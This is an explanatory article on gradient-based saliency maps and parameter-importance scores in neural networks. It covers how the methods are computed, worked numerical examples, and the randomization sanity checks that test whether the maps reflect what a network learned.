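# Gradient-based saliency and parameter importance in neural networks, and whether they can be trusted

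## What a gradient says about an input or a weight

Gradient-based saliency and parameter-importance methods are used to find out which parts of a neural network's computation matter. Saliency methods give each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score meant to show how much it matters to one prediction. For an image, researchers usually display the scores as a second image, called a saliency map. Parameter-importance methods score the numbers that the network learned in training, individually or in groups. Both kinds of score come from derivatives. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, lists pruning (permanently removing low-scoring parts to make a network smaller) and debugging among their current uses.

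The term "saliency map" has a separate meaning in the study of human visual attention, where it refers to a model that predicts where a person will look first in a scene.

### The network, the loss and the backward pass

A neural network is a function of two sets of numbers, its input and its weights. The input might be the pixel values of a photograph or the lists of numbers that represent the words of a sentence. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, which then stay fixed while the inputs vary. An image classifier returns one score per class, such as "beagle" or "basset hound". During training, a loss function compares the output with the right answer and returns a number that measures how wrong the network is. The weights are changed in many small steps, each meant to reduce that number.

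A neural network computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In image networks, a convolutional filter is a small block of weights applied at every position in the image. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) cites work showing that single filters often specialize in edges, shapes or textures. In transformers, the design behind today's language models, an attention head takes each position in a text and blends vectors from other positions, in proportions that depend on the text. Each transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own weight matrices.

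A derivative measures how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes as one weight changes slightly. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for every number that could be changed (Rillo, 2026, *What loss.backward() actually does*).

One could estimate the gradient by changing each number slightly, one at a time, and running the network again. That takes at least one extra run per number, and a large network has billions of them. It is also inaccurate. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that a large change gives the wrong slope because the function curves, and that the computer's rounding errors distort the result when the change is very small.

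Backpropagation avoids both problems. The computer runs the network forward once and stores the intermediate results. It then works backward from the output, multiplying the rate of change of each operation by the rates it has already collected (the chain rule of calculus). In a small example from Rillo, a = 2, b = 3, e = a × b = 6, and L = e × a = 12. L changes with e at a rate of 2, the value of a. Since e also changes with b at a rate of 2, L changes with b at a rate of 2 × 2 = 4. Changing a affects L in two ways, directly at a rate of 6 and through e at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6, for a total rate of 12. Raising a from 2 to 2.01 confirms this, since L rises by 0.1203, about 12 times the increase in a.

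One backward pass gives every derivative of a single output. According to Baydin and colleagues, this typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the function, however many inputs there are. In their test on a physics formula with 50 variables, the backward pass took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula, while nudging each variable in turn took 28.63 times as long. The backward pass needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results until the pass reaches them. The same pass can produce derivatives for both the weights and the inputs, so saliency maps and weight scores can be computed in much the same way.

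### Two gradients of one function

They measure different things, though, as a linear network with two inputs can show. With weights w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1 and inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 10, the network f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ outputs 2 + 10 = 12.

| Number | Value | Gradient of f | Change in f on setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 4 | −2 |
| x₂ | 10 | 1 | −10 |
| w₁ | 4 | 0.5 | −2 |
| w₂ | 1 | 10 | −10 |

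The gradient with respect to the inputs is (4, 1), which is the vector of weights. With the network held fixed, a small change in x₁ would move this prediction four times as much as an equal change in x₂. The gradient with respect to the weights is (0.5, 10), which is the vector of inputs. With the data held fixed, the output is twenty times as sensitive to w₂ as to w₁.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified saliency maps by starting from the same kind of linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight defines the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the input gradient gives that function's weights. The map therefore applies only to that image, since another image activates different ReLU units and so has different local weights.

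A weight's gradient also depends on the input. Changing the toy network's input to x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.5 reverses the ranking of its two weights, although the network is the same. Finding out which weights matter in general, or for a certain kind of text, requires combining gradients over many examples. These are usually gradients of the loss, which also depends on the correct answers.

### A small change and a removal

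The last column of the table ranks the inputs differently from the input gradient. The gradient for x₁ is four times that for x₂, but setting x₂ to zero changes the output five times as much as setting x₁ to zero. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) distinguish sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input changes the output, from marginal effect, which is how much the input, at its actual value, contributes to the prediction. A model can be highly sensitive to an input that contributed nothing. For example, if x₁ were 0, it would contribute nothing, but its gradient would still be 4.

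In this example, multiplying each value by its gradient gives the exact effect of removing it (0.5 × 4 = 2 and 10 × 1 = 10), because the function is linear. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) proved that the methods they compared all match the effect of removing any set of features if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

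Even in a function with a single ReLU, the gradient can miss an input's effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient multiplied by x, yet setting x to zero changes the output from 1 to 0.

The gradient of the loss also approaches zero as a network fits its training data, even for weights the network needs. Suppose the right answer for the toy network is 12 and the loss is half the squared error. The network already outputs 12, so the loss gradient is zero for both weights. Yet deleting w₂ lowers the output to 2 and raises the loss from 0 to 50. Levin and colleagues computed their weight scores on held-out images because a fully trained network has gradients near zero on its training data.

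Most people who use gradient scores want to know the effect of removing something, such as whether a classifier would still label an image "beagle" without certain pixels, or whether a network would still work without a certain filter. But a gradient measures the response to a small change. In *Skeletonization*, from the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky explicitly used a gradient to estimate how much a network's error grows when it loses one unit. They multiplied each unit's output by an imaginary coefficient, 1 for a working unit and 0 for a missing one. They then took the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient at 1 and assumed that the slope would stay the same down to 0.

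Researchers use derivatives to estimate the effect of deleting a weight or an input because measuring it directly takes too much computing time. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla) defined the "saliency" of a weight as the change in the loss caused by deleting it, and called direct measurement prohibitively laborious for a network of about 2,600 weights. Thirty years later, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) gave the same reason, since the exact method has to evaluate a separate version of the network for every weight. Inputs pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Erasing the words of a sentence one at a time takes one run per word, plus one for the intact sentence. For the 65-by-65-pixel pictures used as a test case in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and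 Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), erasing each pixel in turn would take 4,226 runs, while the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass.

The shortcut can work well. Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network on a task in which one of four inputs, A, was enough for a perfect score. Averaged over 100 training runs, removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any other input barely changed it. The gradient estimate was 0.46 for A and within 0.03 of zero for the rest, so it clearly identified A as the most important input, though it underestimated the effect of removing A by more than a factor of ten.

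On another task, the estimate failed with squared error but worked with absolute error. One hidden unit handled a rule that covered fifteen cases, and a second handled a single exception. With squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher than the rule unit, at 0.033 against 0.029. The network had learned the fifteen ordinary cases so well that their gradients had almost vanished, so the one case it still got slightly wrong dominated the sum. With absolute error, whose slope does not shrink as the error does, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17.

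Removing an input or a weight usually means setting it to zero, but it can also mean replacing it with an average value, and the choice can decide the result. Mamalakis and colleagues give the example of a function that sums the cosines of its inputs, evaluated where every input is 0. Each input contributes cos(0) = 1 to the total, but setting it to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. The same problem arises with a black pixel encoded as 0.

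### Comparing two rankings

Scores that are ten times too small can still be useful if they rank the inputs or weights correctly. Much of the evidence about gradient scores therefore comes from comparing rankings, and two measures recur.

Spearman rank correlation replaces the values in each list by their ranks and measures how well the ranks agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. With no ties among n items, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Suppose that removing five filters, A to E, raises the loss by 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, and that their gradient scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. The two rankings differ only in the order of B and C, so S is 1 + 1 = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

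Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked items in one list that are also among the k highest in the other. For the five filters, the top two are A and B in one list and A and C in the other, so the top-2 overlap is one half even though the correlation is 0.9. The overlap is the relevant figure for someone who means to act only on the top-ranked items. Two unrelated rankings of n items share on average a fraction k/n of their top k, so an overlap of 50% is far above the 0.1% expected by chance for the top thousand of a million weights, but no better than chance for the top half of them. Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both short lists and would be one third here. Kim warns readers not to confuse the two measures.

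### Three questions to ask of a score

A saliency score should depend on what the network learned. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a framework for comparing saliency methods, calls this property model sensitivity. A large change to the model, such as replacing its weights with random numbers, should change the map. If a score is the same for a trained network and a random one, it is no evidence about the training. But a score can pass this test and still be misleading. The toy network's input gradient consists only of its learned weights, yet it ranks the two inputs in the wrong order when importance is measured by removing them.

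A second question is whether the score predicts the effect of an intervention, which depends on the intervention. The gradient is right by definition for a tiny change, but it only estimates the effect of zeroing a weight or blanking out part of an image. The only way to check that estimate is to carry out the removal, at least on a sample, and compare the actual effect with the score. The score's faithfulness is how closely the two agree.

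Two gradient scores may not be comparable. Levin and colleagues found that in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, filters in early layers have much larger gradients than filters in late ones. Perhaps early filters do matter more, and the paper offers reasons why they might. But the scale of a weight's gradient also depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the network uses. For example, if f(x) = a × b × x, then at x = 1, setting a = 2 and b = 3 gives gradients of 3 for a and 2 for b. Setting a = 6 and b = 1 gives the same output for every x, but the gradients at x = 1 become 1 and 6, which reverses their order. The gradient with respect to x is 6 in both versions. Kim makes the general point that changing the weights without changing the function leaves input gradients unchanged, so this problem affects weight scores but not saliency maps.

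## How saliency maps are computed

### The plain gradient

The simplest method uses the input gradient unmodified. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) explains a prediction by the gradient of a class's probability with respect to the input features. The size of each entry measures the feature's local influence, and its sign shows whether raising the feature makes the class more or less likely. In one test, a classifier separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. Petal size mattered most for distinguishing it from each species, but in opposite directions, because one has smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other has larger ones.

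Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient into a picture. They ran the image through the network, took the score S for one class, and ran one backward pass to get the derivative of S for every pixel in each of its three color channels. The map shows the largest absolute value among the three:

M(pixel) = max over colors of |∂S/∂x(pixel, color)|

S is the class score before the softmax, the network's last step, which converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. The probability of "beagle" can rise merely because the score for "basset hound" falls, so a saliency map computed from the probability would mix evidence about the two breeds.

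Taking absolute values discards the gradient's sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this gave clearer maps for photographs. They suggested that a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, though both are evidence of a ball. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard dataset. They also capped the highest values at the 99th percentile to prevent a few extreme pixels from leaving the rest of the map almost black.

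Baehrens and colleagues already knew the method's main weakness, which is that the gradient is zero wherever the output is flat. For example, the class probability can peak in the middle of a cluster of similar examples, and the gradient is zero at that peak. Second derivatives still show which feature matters there, but they are also zero if the probability is constant over the whole region.

### Gradient times input

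Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, multiplied each gradient by the value of the input:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

This is a first-order estimate of how much the output would decrease if xᵢ were set to zero. The estimate is exact for linear functions, such as the earlier toy network.

Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, multiplying the gradient by the input produces a map that can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognizes the ball correctly. The maps also look sharper than plain gradients, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself, because an edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

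Scores can also jump when an input barely changes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the example of a single unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). The score of x is 0 just below x = 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output there is still close to 0. The constant −10, called a bias, accounts for the difference between the score and the output.

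Multiplying the gradient by the input also doesn't help where the function is flat. In the earlier example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the product is zero too.

### Integrated Gradients

The method proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gets around flat regions by taking the gradient at many points. The user picks a baseline x′, an input meant to represent the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has traveled:

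IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the path is x = 2α. The function has a slope of 1 until x reaches 1, halfway along the path, and is flat after that. The average slope is therefore 1/2, and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the change in y.

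In practice, an average over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Users can check the approximation by adding up the scores, which should equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.

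The paper also describes a bug that the method exposed in a network for predicting the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbors. The architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of one type with the same number and kinds of bonds contributed identically.

### The choice of baseline

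The score depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the score of x in the example is 0, because y is the same at x = 1 as at the input, x = 2. A baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, and a baseline of −1 gives 2. Each score correctly accounts for the difference in output between the input and its baseline, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret the score.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero. For images it suggests black, though it notes that random noise would also qualify. With a black baseline, however, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for black pixels, so the black ball again gets no attribution. For text, the paper replaces each word's vector of numbers with a vector of zeros. No real word has this vector, but the paper argues that zero is a natural limit because training tends to give unimportant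 words short vectors.

Gradient times input also has a baseline of zero, since it estimates the effect of moving the input to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used as baselines either the average frequencies of the four letters or many shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over the copies.

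Even with a sensible baseline, a feature's score may not match the effect of removing that feature. An example is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 1, a two-input version of the flat function. Either input alone is enough to bring y to its maximum of 1, so setting one of them to zero changes nothing, while setting both to zero lowers y by 1. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a score of 1/2. These scores divide the joint effect fairly, but they are wrong as predictions of the effect of removing either input alone.

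### The axioms

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justified the method by properties that it satisfies, because its authors had found no experiment that could separate a faulty explanation from a faulty network or from the artifacts of altering an image. The main ones are:

- **Completeness:** the scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a nonzero score.
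- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that return the same output for every input have the same scores, whatever their internal structure.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets us read each score as a share of the change in output. Completeness also implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs, that feature must receive the whole change. The plain gradient violates sensitivity in the flat example.

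Training can produce different weights for the same function, depending for example on the random starting point. The argument for implementation invariance is that an explanation should not change with such accidents. Any method that uses only true gradients of the function is implementation invariant, and according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), so is SmoothGrad, described below. The drawback is that scores from these methods carry no information about how a network computes its output internally.

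Two further axioms require that a feature the function ignores gets a score of zero, and that when two networks are combined linearly, their scores combine in the same way. Together with completeness and implementation invariance, these axioms narrow the choice to methods that integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values.

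Averaging over several paths instead of using one can give different scores. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 in the output to x₁, the smaller input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from economics, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over every order. It gives each input 1/2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

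### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a baseline but needs only one backward pass once the network has run on both. At each nonlinear unit, it replaces the slope with the change in the unit's output from baseline to input, divided by the change in the number entering the unit. In the flat example, the number entering the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. The score of x is then 2 × 1/2 = 1, as with Integrated Gradients.

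Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share of the score among the unit's inputs, in proportion to how much each input contributed to the unit's weighted sum. A common version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the weighted sum in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Under certain conditions, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT both reduce to gradient times input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proved that ε-LRP does so when every nonlinearity is a ReLU, ε is negligible, and the denominator includes the bias. LRP replaces each unit's slope with its output divided by its input, and for a ReLU that ratio equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. DeepLIFT reduces to gradient times input if the ReLU network also has no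 biases and the baseline is zero. Integrated Gradients does too under these conditions, because scaling the input up from zero never switches a ReLU on or off. The flat example has a bias, the 1 in 1 − x, which is why DeepLIFT gives 1 there and ε-LRP gives 0.

ε-LRP can fail with other nonlinearities. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so the ratio of output to input becomes very large when the input is near 0. In the paper's tests, these large ratios concentrated the scores on a few features.

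Since DeepLIFT works through the network unit by unit, its scores can depend on how the network is built. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* demonstrates this with two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

They agree on every input, and at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 both output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0) where one is needed, the scores of x₁ and x₂ are:

| Method | Scores in f | Scores in g |
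|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, bias left out of the denominator | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

If the denominator includes the bias, LRP gives 3 and −1 for both networks, as gradient times input does. Whether LRP satisfies implementation invariance in a ReLU network therefore depends on whether the denominator includes the bias, and users may not know which version they are using.

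### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved an image along a line so short that a person could not tell its two ends apart, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably on the way. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

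M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

The noise is Gaussian, and a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best. The maps changed little beyond 50 samples. M can be the plain gradient or another gradient-based map. Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested averaging nearby gradients to reduce the influence of outliers in the training data.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, on 200 images, because they had no correct map to compare with. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in the speckle might matter to the network, in which case a smoother map would be less accurate. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, and that these values add further noise to the map.

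SmoothGrad helps little in flat regions. The flat example has a scale from 0 to 2, so noise of 20% has a standard deviation of 0.4. Fewer than 1% of the samples around x = 2 fall below 1, where the slope is nonzero, so the averaged gradient is only about 0.006.

### Guided Backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes the backward pass to produce sharper pictures of what activates a unit deep inside an image network. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU only if the unit was active in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation keeps this rule and also sets negative returning signals to zero at every ReLU.

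The result is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes, and it can miss inputs that lower a class's score. In the network f above, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1 when x₁ is 3. But the signal passed back to ReLU(x₂) is negative, so x₂ always gets a score of 0.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reported that the Guided Backpropagation maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph looked nearly the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that Guided Backpropagation maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

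### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues stopped the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where filters tend to respond to whole parts of objects but still keep track of where those parts are. Each filter k produces a grid of activations, Aᵏ. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the Z positions of the grid, which gives the filter a single weight, and then adds up the grids using these weights:

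αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ over positions of ∂S/∂Aᵏ(position)

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one filter has weight 0.5 and another has weight −0.2. Where their activations are 4 and 5, the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so the map shows 1. Where they are 0 and 5, the sum is −1, and the final ReLU changes it to 0. The ReLU is meant to keep only the evidence for the class, since negative regions probably belong to other objects.

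Grad-CAM's map is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for the classifier VGG-16. It can locate a tiger cat, but it cannot show whether the stripes or the ears led to the label. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying this map by the one from Guided Backpropagation, which leaves out negative evidence, so the combined map leaves it out too.

In a test of how well maps locate the labeled object, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5% with VGG-16, compared with 61.1% for the plain gradient. The test measures how well maps agree with boxes that people drew around objects, so even a perfectly accurate map would do badly if the network recognized a boat by the water around it.

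### Recent uses on images and text

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) redefines the contributions in LRP so that the method never divides by values close to zero. When images were reduced to a small percentage of their highest-scoring pixels, classifiers were more accurate if the scores came from the new method than if they came from earlier versions of LRP.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each one by a vector called an embedding. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) used gradient times input on these vectors to train models in mathematics. In the usual training method, a program checks the model's final answer, and every token of the solution receives the same credit or blame. GRAIL gives more credit or blame to tokens with high saliency. It takes the gradient of the loss on the final answer with respect to each token's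 embedding, multiplies it by the embedding entry by entry, and uses the length of the resulting vector as the token's saliency.

The raw scores differed by orders of magnitude, so the researchers took logarithms, rescaled them and capped the extremes. They also corrected some scores by hand. They gave the formatting marker just before the answer a neutral weight because it could score high merely for being close to the answer.

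Across five models and six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher than with equal credit. This gain shows that the scores were useful for training, but not that they predict what deleting a token would do. The vector's length also differs from the first-order estimate of a deletion's effect, which is the sum of the vector's entries. If the products for a two-number embedding are 3 and −3, the estimated effect of setting the embedding to zero is 0, but the length is about 4.2.

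## What happens to saliency maps when the network or its labels are randomized

Adebayo and colleagues point out that visual appeal often guided the design of saliency methods, but it is a poor guide. They compared maps for Inception v3, a large image classifier, with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that draws a line wherever the brightness changes sharply. The edge drawings looked strikingly like some of the maps, and the lines often fell on the object that seemed to justify the label. But an edge detector uses no network or training data, so its output doesn't depend on what a classifier has learned. They therefore proposed two tests of whether a saliency map does.

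### The two tests

The first test replaces learned weights with random numbers, recomputes the map for the same image, and compares it with the original. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in two ways. In cascading randomization, they re-initialized the layer nearest the output, then the one below it, and so on until no learned weights remained. In independent randomization, they re-initialized a single layer and kept the learned weights in all the others, which helps locate the layers a map depends on.

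In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained new networks of the same design on them. Because shuffling leaves no rule connecting images to labels, a network can only memorize them. The researchers trained each network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of its training images, while its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, those maps would not describe the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

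For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs, and randomized it in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. On MNIST, the small networks classified about 99% of new images correctly. The findings were the same whether the new weights were drawn from a normal or a uniform distribution. The label test used only the small networks.

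### Measuring the similarity of two maps

The paper used four measures of similarity. Two are Spearman rank correlations over the pixels, one using signed scores and one using absolute values. The absolute version counts a pixel as unchanged when it goes from strong evidence for a class to strong evidence against it. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges.

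To find out what counts as low similarity, the researchers compared maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures for the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. A clearly positive value therefore means that some of the original map remains after randomization.

### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, meaning their maps changed when the weights or the labels were randomized. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were random.

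Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it. For a network trained on shuffled digit labels, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network to predict a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, and computed Guided Backpropagation maps for one X-ray before and after randomizing every weight. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who used such a map to check the model would be equally reassured by an untrained one.

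The first version of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues wrongly called Guided Backpropagation completely invariant to the weights. In a correction, they explain that it is invariant only to the weights of the higher layers, and that randomizing the lower layers distorts the map. Even when the whole network is randomized, the map still looks much like the input image.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still recognizable after the researchers had randomized several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation between the original maps and those from the randomized network also stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomization began. The signed results on Inception v3 were the same for these two methods and the plain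 gradient, so the methods differ only if one ignores the signs.

According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that their method passes when the test uses signed scores. They are right to use signed scores, because the signs carry meaning. But the method still fails when maps are drawn from absolute values, which is a common way to display them.

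### Why the image shows through

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both multiply a term that depends on the network by the input or its distance from the baseline, neither of which depends on the network. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and a trained network's gradient is (3, 2, −1, 2). The products are 0, 0.2, −0.5 and 2. If a random network's gradient is (1, 3, 2, 1.5), its products are 0, 0.3, 1 and 1.5. In absolute value, both lists rank the pixels in order of brightness, so their rank correlation is 1, and it stays at 1 if we flip any of the signs in the random gradient. The rank correlation of the signed products, however, ranges from −1 to 1 over the eight ways of choosing signs for the last three entries, and averages 0.

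Adebayo and colleagues multiplied real images by two unrelated random vectors and found that the structure of the image dominates the product, especially for images like MNIST digits, where most pixels are zero. A zero pixel gets a score of zero whatever the gradient is, so the outline of the digit appears in every map.

A linear model shows the same thing in its simplest form. Its gradient is the vector of weights w, so random weights turn the gradient map into white noise. Integrated Gradients gives (x − x′) × w, where x′ is the baseline, and with random weights this is a noisy copy of the image. (One version of the paper prints an extra factor of one half here. It is a slip, since the gradient equals w all along the path and so does its average.)

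The plain gradient has no such multiplier, but in a convolutional network it can still trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that applies one 3-by-3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. Each pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there and changes at edges, where the pattern changes.

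A single row of pixels is enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose the row is 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and each unit computes ReLU(2 × a pixel − the next pixel). Every unit is active except the one that spans the step from 1 to 5, where 2 × 1 − 5 is negative. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient of the units' summed output is 1 on both flat stretches, −1 just before the step and 2 just after it. The map therefore marks the edge, even though the filter was not trained to find edges.

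Guided Backpropagation has a stronger tendency of this kind. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), which found that the method partly recovers the input and, under certain conditions, does so even with random weights. In a single layer of many random filters, a filter is active when the weighted sum of the pixels is positive, which means it partly matches the image. Adding up the active filters therefore produces something that resembles the image. The true gradient adds up the same filters with positive and negative coefficients from the layers above, so much of the resemblance cancels. Guided Backpropagation sets the negative signals to zero, so they cannot cancel the positive ones. This also fits the correction to the paper, since the lower layers supply the filters and the upper layers supply only the coefficients.

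Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation are insensitive to the upper layers for a related reason. They pass only positive contributions backward, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying by many such matrices tends to turn every starting signal to nearly the same direction. Suppose each layer's matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). A signal that starts as (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). One that starts as (0, 1) ends as (13, 14). If the two starting signals stood for different classes, their maps would be almost identical after three layers.

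### Whether the choice of images decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a map may stay the same after randomization because it was correct both before and after. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the map will highlight the digit both for a random network that responds to any ink and for a trained network that recognizes the digit. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of the problem, since many show a single centered object.

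In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder. It determines what the network learns, and it also determines which images the researchers test the map on. To find the effect of training on the map S of an image x, one should therefore average over the tasks t that the image could belong to:

effect at x = Σₜ [S(x; network trained on t) − S(x; random network)] × P(t | x)

The original test uses only the natural task. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones in which they knew where a correct map should point.

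In one experiment, researchers deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognize whether a digit was complete. An intact 3 can be an input for both this task and ordinary digit recognition. When the network was trained on the new task, its Guided Backpropagation map for an intact 3 differed clearly from a random network's map.

They also drew a rectangle or a circle next to some of the digits. One network learned to identify the shape and another learned to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

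The last task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. One picture in each pair came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the label was always that picture's class. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a pretrained network on these pairs until it was right about 77% of the time. Both methods then highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for the pretrained network before fine-tuning covered both pictures.

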